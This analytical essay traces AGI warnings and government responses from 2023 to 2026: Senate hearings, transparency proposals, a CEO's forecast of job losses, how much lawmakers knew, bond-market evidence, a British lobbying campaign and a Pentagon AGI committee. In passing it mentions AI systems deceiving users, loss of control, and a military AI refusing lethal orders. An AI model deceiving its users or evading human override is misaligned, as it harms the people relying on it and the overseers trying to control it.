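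Saunders was at least as worried about readiness for AGI as about its timing. Nobody knew how to make sure an AGI would be safe and controlled. OpenAI had set up a team to work on the problem, but it no longer existed because its leaders and many researchers had quit after struggling to get resources. For long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

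Saunders asked for independent testing before and after a system's release, an independent oversight body, and a clear point of contact in government for employees with concerns. He also made the general legitimacy argument that when a technology could seriously endanger everybody, its makers shouldn't decide alone how to handle the danger, and scientists and ordinary citizens need a part in the decision.

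When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, but said it would probably take longer, so "in as little as three years" was not his best guess. Blumenthal had been less careful in his opening remarks, where he began treating the early end of the forecasts as representative before any witness had spoken. He mentioned 10 or 20 years, but then said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Toner's written testimony attributed that range only to some people in the companies.

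The other two witnesses doubted that the date mattered much. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators he had attended conferences full of computer scientists who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from wiping out humanity. He found it hard to decide whether he agreed with them, but the policies they wanted, such as licensing and legal liability, were almost the same as those he wanted for deepfakes and biased algorithms. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said she didn't know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. She thought pursuing AGI might be a mistake in itself, and preferred models built for particular tasks because they would be easier to test and control. Blumenthal agreed with Harris that the date wasn't that important, because the abuses were already happening.

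The overlap between the policies helps legislators, who can vote for audits and whistleblower protection without believing anything about AGI. But it also makes it unclear what the forecast contributed, and it may hide a problem with timing. Suppose Congress took two years to pass the witnesses' measures, and the agencies took another two to hire people and write rules. The system would be ready in September 2028, which is a year too late if AGI is three years away, though early enough if it is fifteen. Someone who believed the short end of Toner's range would need faster and harsher measures than those all the witnesses could support.

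The warning was only one of the subjects discussed that afternoon. In the transcript published by Hendrix, senators ask about election deepfakes, privacy, payment for journalists, child abuse images and OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, but they hardly ask about AGI by name until the end. Senator John Kennedy told the panel that the American people didn't understand what the witnesses were talking about and added, "frankly, many times, neither do I".

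### October 2024: two proposals

An essay in TIME the following month was more optimistic about the hearing. It argued that Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as hype or metaphor, and that the witnesses might finally have changed that. Its main evidence was two remarks by Hawley and Blumenthal, including the one about one to three years. But these two senators had already written a framework for licensing AI companies, so their interest is weak evidence of what the other ninety-eight thought.

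The TIME essay called on Washington to take AGI seriously, require companies to tell the government what was happening with their most powerful systems, and secure those systems against theft. The essayist also wanted the public to be informed and involved, but thought the public needed less persuading than officials did. In a July 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, most Americans said they expected AGI within five years, and 82% wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately. Like Toner and Harris, the essayist thought the proposed measures would be sensible even if AGI weren't possible.

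Dean Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures in the same month, the first of which was that companies announce major new capabilities. They also wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, partly so that users could tell whether a strange behaviour was intended, and partly because people have a democratic right to know what the systems around them are for. Companies would publish their safety cases too, with sensitive details removed, and no regulator would have to approve them. Employees would get roughly the whistleblower protections in the final version of the vetoed California bill.

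Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. They noted that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected a new species smarter than humans, and they were deeply uncertain themselves. When the possibilities range that widely, a public that can't see what companies are building might pass ill-informed laws or fail to act when it should. A sceptic about AGI can accept that reasoning and see disclosure as a good way to prove the worriers wrong.

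The idea gained support. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) described a growing coalition of experts who wanted more transparency, including Ball, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Ball, who had helped develop the idea, also joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a note in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

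### March 2025: a columnist and a former official

In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, two *New York Times* journalists told a general audience to take AGI seriously. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) expected one or more companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had built AGI, which he defined as a general-purpose system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This prediction is easier to check than most because it is about what companies will claim, but a company could make the claim early for commercial reasons.

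Kevin Roose had once scoffed at the idea that AGI might be near. He changed his mind partly because the people closest to the technology tended to be the most worried, the opposite of what he remembered from covering social media companies in 2010. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Roose that AI systems much smarter than humans at almost everything were a year or two off. Roose acknowledged that executives profit from such talk, but said plenty of independent experts agreed with them. He also pointed to rapid progress. One OpenAI model scored 9% on a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, and another, released several months later, scored 74%.

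He wanted institutions to start preparing. Much of the advice he had heard was for things they should be doing anyway, such as modernising the energy supply, strengthening defences against hackers and teaching people about AI in schools, so he expected little of the effort to be wasted even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036. This is a strong argument for measures that are worthwhile anyway, but a weaker one for measures that only make sense if AGI is close, and his list contained hardly any of those.

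Roose also believed that most governments and big companies already thought it obvious that powerful AI would shift the balance of military and political power, and were spending huge sums to build it first. Yet he saw no realistic plan at any level of government to deal with the risks. If he was right, governments had taken the message that AGI may be near as a reason to race but not to prepare.

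Ezra Klein, a *Times* columnist, interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been a senior adviser on AI in the Biden White House, for his podcast after Buchanan left government. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025) that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen to take the possibility more seriously. Lee asked what taking it seriously would mean, which was a fair question for most of the people who gave this warning in 2024 and 2025.

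Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the leading companies' methods, wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* (2025) that Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent, but he completely agreed that it would matter a lot when it came. Someone could hold that view and still support everything on Roose's list.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a more fundamental criticism. In *The AGI Mythology*, it cites the Klein interview to argue that, under both Biden and Trump, the US government set out to help American companies get ahead in a race to AGI. It adds that talk of AGI gave governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of existing systems, as though the race would continue whatever they did. On this account, Buchanan was explaining the beliefs behind a policy that already favoured the companies, rather than breaking a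 silence.

### May 2025: Amodei's warning about jobs

Amodei, who was building the technology himself, gave the most prominent warning of 2025. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said companies and governments had to stop sugar-coating this. He thought that most of the people affected were unaware of it, and that lawmakers either didn't understand it or didn't believe it. He said that he and his peers, as producers of the technology, had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

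Amodei made both halves of the preparedness argument, though about jobs rather than AGI. He said that warning people would give them time to adapt. He also said that democracy relies on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, so if AI takes that leverage away, political power could become dangerously concentrated. He suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution, and pointed out that the tax was not in his economic interest.

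He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's latest models. He acknowledged the contradiction but said workers were a little better off if the company managed to warn them. He compared AI to a train that nobody could stop but people could still steer. Axios also reported that other AI chief executives had expressed the same fear in private. If so, their public silence about jobs had little to do with worry about starting a race, since their companies were already in one.

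A listener could reasonably suspect that a prediction of mass unemployment also serves to advertise the product that would cause it. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss, even in light of Amodei's policy requests. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic (2025) asked for rules that would make companies' safety practices public "while preserving private sector agility". A company that was exaggerating to impress customers might ask for such light rules, but so might one that sincerely believed its competitors would continue regardless of what it did.

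The prediction is easier to check than the motive. Fourteen months later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reported that the economist, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026. Unemployment had not risen more among workers in the jobs most exposed to automation by Claude, Anthropic's model, than among other workers. But hiring had weakened among young people in exposed jobs, where Amodei had expected trouble to start.

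These figures count against a sudden collapse in the first year, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the following year either. But Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. He changed his emphasis in May 2026, when he suggested that automating 90% of a job might let people do far more of the remaining 10%, and again in June, when he returned to warning of significant and enduring job losses. Anthropic deserves some credit because its own economist publicly contradicted the most alarming version of its chief executive's forecast.

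### Restraint, readiness and warning while building

By 2025, people were using similar forecasts to ask for different things. Leahy and Alfour wanted AGI development to stop, and Hogarth wanted governments to take it out of private hands. Both warnings would have failed if officials had retrained workers but let AGI arrive on schedule. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a ban, renewed the demand for a halt in October 2025. Buchanan and Roose wanted institutions to be ready for AGI by roughly the forecast date. Amodei also wanted people to be ready, but he was helping to determine when it would arrive. Toner and Saunders were between these positions, since they wanted rules that could become restraints if the companies' predictions came true.

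Some ways of preparing for AGI work against efforts to slow it down. Roose's list of sensible precautions includes modernising the energy supply, but electricity is one of the things that limit how fast companies can build data centres. A government that followed his advice could therefore bring AGI closer. A legislator who hears only that AGI is coming and that the country must get ready has no particular reason to notice this risk.

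The speakers also differed in what they knew and what they stood to gain. Saunders had given up his job, and Hawley told the witnesses that, unlike the executives, they had no vested interest in painting a rosy picture. But people who leave a company no longer see its newest models, so their evidence becomes outdated. Amodei could see the newest models but had much to gain from people believing they were powerful. Roose had neither a stake in the companies nor direct access to their unreleased systems, and relied heavily on what insiders told him.

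Hardly any of them addressed the fear that had kept people quiet in the 2010s. The exceptions were Toner, who gave senators a reason not to panic about China, and Ball and Kokotajlo, who designed their disclosures to protect companies' methods. Most of the rest treated the race as already under way.

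## Were officials and citizens really uninformed, and was silence the reason?

People who aren't preparing for AGI may not have heard the forecasts, may not believe them, or may believe them but have more urgent things to do. Most of the people who warned about AGI between 2023 and 2025 assumed the first explanation, that legislators and the public didn't know what the companies expected. A public announcement mainly helps people who haven't heard. Silence can also contribute to disbelief, because a forecast that few respectable people will repeat looks like a fringe view. But silence hardly explains why people who already believe the forecasts do nothing.

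### What lawmakers and their staff knew

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who worked on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath), a published conversation about the trip, he recalls wondering whether staffers would dismiss talk of human extinction as science fiction, but most were open to it. The typical staffer thought AI was really important but had about a hundred other priorities, and badly wanted somebody to explain the subject. Staffers asked him what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced AI.

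Many staffers seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad somebody else was. In about 10% of the offices, the member of Congress was thinking about introducing AI legislation or playing a large part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill.

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, found something similar in Britain. She briefed over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third were MPs, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. This mostly meant that they occasionally used ChatGPT for tasks like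 drafting a speech, and their staff knew slightly more.

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them directly to parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that the parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. She also quotes an American advocate who met with congressional offices in December 2024. According to the advocate, at least five of them, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Senators on a Judiciary subcommittee had discussed OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers at a public hearing three months earlier.

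All this evidence comes from advocates, who have an interest in finding that lawmakers need their help. Wasil got most of his meetings by emailing technology staffers, and García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, so neither met a random sample. It's hard to say which way that biases the results. Legislators who already follow AI closely may see no need for a briefing, but those who find the subject boring will probably decline too. The 80–85% figure is also an impression, since nobody tested what the parliamentarians knew.

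Neither Wasil nor García Martínez reports asking lawmakers when they expected AGI. A staffer who needed language models explained probably had no considered view about timelines, but nobody measured this directly.

Knowledge also varied widely within governments. While García Martínez was meeting parliamentarians who knew AI mainly through ChatGPT, Peter Kyle, the cabinet minister for science and technology, told the 2025 Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic". Ben Buchanan had expected AGI soon while working in the Biden White House. So the premise that officials were uninformed is much truer of ordinary legislators than of the few people in each government whose job was AI.

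### What investors believed

Another claim in the preparedness argument is that investors were already acting on the expectation of AGI, and Anthropic's fundraising seems at first to confirm it. In April 2023, VentureBeat described company documents, obtained by TechCrunch, that showed Anthropic aiming to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. Investors valued the company at nearly $5 billion that May, according to Fortune (2023), and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion.

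But an investor can pay these prices without expecting AGI. Suppose that in May 2023 an investor thought Anthropic had a 2% chance of becoming worth a trillion dollars and would otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the wait and dilution from new shares, a fair price for the company was $20 billion, four times its actual valuation, so buying would make sense even though the investor was 98% sure of losing everything. Anthropic also came close to a trillion dollars partly by selling businesses a very popular coding tool, which an investor could have hoped for without any view about AGI.

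Government bonds give a better idea of what investors in general believe, because almost every large investor holds them and their price doesn't depend on which AI company wins. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that short timelines should make real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, very high. They started from a standard rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die before they can spend their savings. σ measures how much they dislike having a lot to spend in some years and little in others.

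People who expect AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher real interest rates. If ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 1% and σ, their aversion to uneven consumption over time, is 1, then expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Expecting extinction raises the rate by raising ρ. But Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the US 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less.

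That conclusion holds for confident forecasts but is much less secure for modest probabilities. Suppose, with the same numbers, that growth either stays at 2% for ten years or jumps to 30% after the fifth. If everyone is certain of the jump, the ten-year real rate should be 17%. If they give it a 30% chance, the rate should be about 5.6%, and if they give it 10%, only about 3.8%. The effect shrinks so quickly because even a 10% chance that a bond will be worthless takes only 10% off its price, which adds about one percentage point to a ten-year yield.

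The US ten-year real rate rose by more than two and a half points during 2022, so an extra point from AI would have been hard to spot. Chow and colleagues allowed for uncertainty and still found that a prominent forecast of the time, which put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, implied substantially higher rates than they observed. But they could easily have missed investors who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and that chance is high enough for a government to take seriously.

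Critics also pointed out that believers in short timelines can't easily profit by betting on higher interest rates. If they are right, by the time they could collect they will be dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A sensible believer would spend more now instead, and a few people doing that wouldn't move the market.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. In the academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note that the prospect of AI-driven growth might raise share prices but the prospect of extinction should lower them. Growth could also lower them by raising interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

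In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases when users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved their median date for AGI earlier. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors as a group take seriously the possibility that AI will transform living standards or endanger humanity.

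But on the rule Chow and colleagues used, good news about AI progress should push yields up. On the simplest model, the falls in yields mean that a typical release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made extreme outcomes such as extinction slightly less likely. One would expect neither from faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. One is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them by buying bonds. Another, which Kung and Paron explore in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that AI growth improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero.

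By 2026, commentators were using AI to explain both rises and falls in bond yields. In August, Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported that a JPMorgan strategist had suggested investors expected an AI boom. In October, after yields fell sharply, Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to fears about AI. Companies also borrow heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates whatever anyone thinks about AGI. We therefore can't tell from bond yields how many investors expect AGI.

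A few investors were backing AI companies on a large scale by 2023, but there is little sign that investors in general expected AGI soon. This somewhat vindicates the people who kept quiet in the 2010s. If the investors who held most of the world's capital were ignoring AGI, a convincing public warning could have drawn a lot of new money into building it. That worry is weaker now that a single AI company can raise $65 billion at once.

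### When the public expected AGI

Researchers have often asked how people feel about AI but seldom when they expect it to reach human level. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024 when, if ever, AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. About 72% said never. Around 13% expected it within ten years, and only 5% within five. Respondents weren't dismissive of AI in general, since 83% expected it to produce major medical breakthroughs.

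In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey, by contrast, most Americans expected AGI within five years. Swedes and Americans are unlikely to differ that much. The surveys had different pollsters, one of them an advocacy group, but the wording probably explains a lot of the gap. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, so it is a stricter standard than AGI. The Swedish respondents also had to choose between "will" and "will not", which is awkward for anyone who has never thought about the question. And more of them expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%). Many of them therefore can't have been picturing superintelligence as a step beyond human-level AI.

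Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for the same odds was 2116.

About a quarter of the Swedes invited to take the survey completed it, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. Still, if large majorities can appear to believe either "within five years" or "never", the public probably had no settled view in 2023 and 2024. Probably few of the Americans who told a pollster "five years" were planning their careers around that forecast, either.

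### What senators heard in 2023

Senators had several chances to hear about AGI well before Toner and Saunders testified in 2024. On 16 May 2023, the subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal questioned Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and an IBM executive (Hendrix). When Blumenthal brought up jobs, Altman replied that AI would affect them and that government would have to do most of the work to mitigate the impact. But he was also "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be" (CNN 2023).

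The witnesses on 25 July were more alarming. They were Dario Amodei; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In opening remarks published by his office, Senator Blumenthal said the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" and was already here. Bengio (2023) wrote in his testimony that he and other leading AI scientists now believed human-level AI could arrive within two decades, "and possibly within the next few years". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he added at the hearing that a five-year timeline was "really worrisome", because people would need longer to deal with the threats to democracy and national security. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the central problem of his research as how humans could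 keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

Bengio was making the preparation half of the preparedness argument publicly to legislators, but few of them were in the room. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists nine senators as present in May and only five in July. These lists are a rough guide, since senators come and go and their staff may watch. In the same few months, staff were still asking Wasil very basic questions in his meetings.

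### Why the message didn't get through

From mid-2023 on, silence can't be the whole reason legislators didn't know that leading researchers thought AGI might be near. If it had been the main reason, most of them should have learned this from the burst of public warnings that year. Yet in late 2024 and early 2025, García Martínez was still meeting parliamentarians who knew very little about AI.

Lack of time explains a good deal of this. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez found that few staffers could spend much time on AI even when they wanted to. A forecast can be public for years without reaching people this busy, and publishing another one doesn't give them more time. Both she and Wasil made progress by asking for meetings and answering basic questions in person,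 which takes much more work than speaking openly.

Many lawmakers who did hear the warnings had reasons to doubt them. Some told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating to attract investment. One was confident that if a company developed a dangerously risky system, its board would stop it. The experts also disagreed. A legislator who had consulted AI researchers as a group in 2023 would have heard that machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at everything by 2047, and economists tended to expect it later still. Most researchers weren't hiding short timelines. They didn't have them. (The same researchers did give a 10% chance by 2027, which a careful legislator might have found alarming enough.)

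Everyday experience encouraged the doubts. One British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She thinks that view is fairly common. A forecast from a stranger does little to change it, and she thinks people learn more from seeing one robot do a backflip than from any polished argument.

Companies also lobbied. Several parliamentarians, especially MPs, told García Martínez that technology firms often came to talk about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. She also cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, but only 18 worked for OpenAI, and the other three companies lobby about many things besides AI. The count shows how easily these firms can get a hearing, but it doesn't establish how much lobbying contributed to a typical legislator's ignorance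 of AGI. The companies' chief executives were also warning about AGI in public at the same time.

Deliberate silence was part of the reason, but it came more from fear of looking foolish than from fear of a race. Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted about 10–20 specialists in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control AI. The vast majority of the people he asked in the field had never spoken to congressional staff. Many of those he consulted thought such conversations were important and neglected but couldn't tell whether he should go ahead, and a fairly prominent one explicitly told him not to. The worry was that a clumsy newcomer might do damage, and some readers of his account who had worked on AI policy thought it was justified.

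Wasil was also cautious with staffers. He mentioned superintelligence and loss of control only as items in a longer list of dangers, and later thought he should have emphasised them more. He found that the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him and his peers from simply telling officials what they believed. So even a staffer who met one of the few people trying to inform them might not have heard much about AGI.

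This caution was probably excessive. Wasil met much less ridicule than he had feared. Staffers and MPs warned ControlAI that no parliamentarian would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred had done so by February 2026. Most of these people had agreed to a meeting and heard a practised pitch, and AI had become more impressive by then. Still, franker outreach in 2023 would very likely have informed more legislators.

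The lack of outreach also had more mundane causes. Some people in the field recalled that their colleagues had focused on the executive branch rather than Congress and, before ChatGPT, had few concrete policies to ask for. An advocate quoted by García Martínez estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every person trying to persuade policymakers.

The effect of the earlier silence, in the 2010s, is harder to judge because we can't know what would have happened if researchers had said more. Congressional staff in 2023 had ChatGPT and constant news about AI, and still hadn't found time to learn the basics. Their predecessors in 2018 would probably have given little attention to a forecast of AGI based on far weaker systems. Earlier openness might have mattered more to civil servants and academics, who could have spent those years developing expertise and policies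 for legislators to use once they became interested.

### The gap in 2026

In September 2026, Axios wrote that most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of its builders feared it could severely damage or destroy humanity. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His warning drew 142 million views on X. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who was staying at the company, responded that he put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at over 10%. Within two days, members of Congress from both parties called for action.

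Most legislators must know by now that people inside the companies expect extremely powerful AI soon, but they can't try the unreleased models that alarm those insiders. According to Axios, the companies have new models weeks before the public does, and early training data on later ones months in advance. An independent test result, or an hour with one of those models, would now do more to convince a doubtful legislator than another forecast.

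## What did governments do once they were told?

ControlAI, the British campaign group that found lawmakers so unfamiliar with AI, also recorded what those lawmakers did after hearing its warning. That makes its campaign the best available test of whether telling politicians leads them to act. In most other cases, it's hard to tell whether a government acted because of warnings about AGI, a new product, a hacking incident or voters' electricity bills. Governments also had competing aims, sometimes trying to monitor or restrain AI companies and sometimes trying to help them beat Chinese competitors.

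### The British campaign

ControlAI began in December 2024 with about three people and no parliamentary contacts. They wrote to parliamentarians, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a short statement. Signatories note that experts and AI executives have warned of extinction, declare that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and urge the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement gives no date for the arrival of superintelligent AI, so a lawmaker could sign it without believing that AGI was near.

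By January 2026, more than 110 lawmakers had signed, according to Andrea (2026), who wrote about the campaign for ControlAI. By 5 May the total was 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author that compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both disclose their ties to ControlAI. They belong to a volunteer community that some of its staff founded, got some of their data from it, and let it comment on their draft.

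Both accounts report that about one in two briefed lawmakers signed. The assessment's figure is 48.5%, which excludes anyone who already supported the cause or signed without a meeting. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78. So unless some meetings included several politicians, many of the 125 who signed were not persuaded in a meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably also easier to persuade than their colleagues, so briefing all of Parliament would presumably convert fewer than half.

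Even so, the campaign almost certainly caused most of these signatures. According to lgonza, when it started, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. More than a hundred British politicians are very unlikely to have signed one without being asked.

ControlAI collected signatures quickly. It won the support of 93 parliamentarians at Westminster in sixteen months, or about 70 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, on a much more familiar subject. The comparison with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, is less encouraging. ControlAI had no law after sixteen months, while Big Ask had a climate bill in the government's legislative programme within eighteen months and an Act of Parliament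 two years after that. But Big Ask also had more than a hundred staff and a public that already accepted the problem.

The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction by the end of January 2026. On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment in the Commons to add emergency powers to a government bill on cybersecurity. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that seemed likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously damage national security or kill many people. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

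The debates only drew more attention to the issue. The amendment would better prepare the government for an emergency, when it might otherwise lose hours finding the legal authority for a shutdown. But the Commons had not considered it by early May, and backbenchers' amendments rarely pass without the government's support.

ControlAI had much less contact with the people who could give that support. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The assessors warn that this isn't a fair comparison, since ControlAI deliberately concentrated on ordinary parliamentarians. It also briefed the Prime Minister's office. But ministers largely decide what goes into bills and budgets, so the politicians ControlAI mostly warned could speak up but couldn't do much preparing themselves.

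### Hearings in Canada and a roundtable in Washington

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea credits to the group's work. This is plausible given the witnesses, who included Andrea, a colleague, Connor Leahy (who now directs ControlAI's American work), and people from two other organisations that have long warned about superintelligence. The witness list also suggests that lawmakers heard a lot from one side of the debate. Neither Andrea nor lgonza reports that any legislation followed.

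In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by the spring of 2026. ControlAI says it has also helped citizens send their elected officials more than 195,000 messages supporting a ban on superintelligence. These figures measure effort, and decisions that resulted from it are much harder to find.

Some members of Congress were worried by then. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and policy experts to a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Representative Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us,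 but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

Other members asked about federal employees giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography, AI's energy use, and whether a military AI might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Many brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. At least some of the members' anxiety therefore came from a company's disclosure of a specific capability, and there is little reason to attribute the rest to forecasts of AGI. The roundtable committed nobody to any action, and Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible limits in place.

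### A committee to plan for AGI

Four months earlier, Congress had ordered the Defense Department to plan for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the country's second-highest-ranking military officer chair the committee, which must meet at least every three months. It must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast, over several time horizons, the technologies that could lead to AGI, and work out how humans could override such systems.

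The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish everything that isn't classified. This is remarkably close to what the preparedness argument asks for. Senior officials have to make their own forecast, prepare a plan and show much of it to the public. (The law never defines AGI, though, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had to borrow a definition from IBM.)

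Talk of AGI must have influenced this law. Senator Mike Rounds, who had introduced an earlier version in July 2025, put AGI in the committee's name (Rounds 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*). A senator responding to deepfakes or electricity prices wouldn't have done that. But the talk needn't have come from people worried about safety. Two of the committee's six duties concern what America's adversaries might do with advanced AI, and a congressional commission had already recommended racing China to AGI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists the committee among five policy wins in the act, but someone who mainly feared China could have been just as pleased.

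So far there is little sign that the order has made the Pentagon better prepared. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, is a member of the committee by law. Six weeks after the deadline for setting it up, he gave a House subcommittee a long account of the department's AI work. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes an official AI platform with 1.2 million users, more than 60,000 AI agents already in use, and plans for computing centres of over 100 megawatts to train very large models on classified data. It mentions neither AGI nor the committee, though the committee may well have existed by then.

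Staff to carry out a careful plan are also scarce. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In October 2026, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* that Stanley's office deal with the shortage and decide how often its forum for discussing such problems should meet.

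The act as a whole had the same emphasis. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The section that created the committee expires on 31 December 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, the government's main body for planning for AGI could shut down just when it is most needed.

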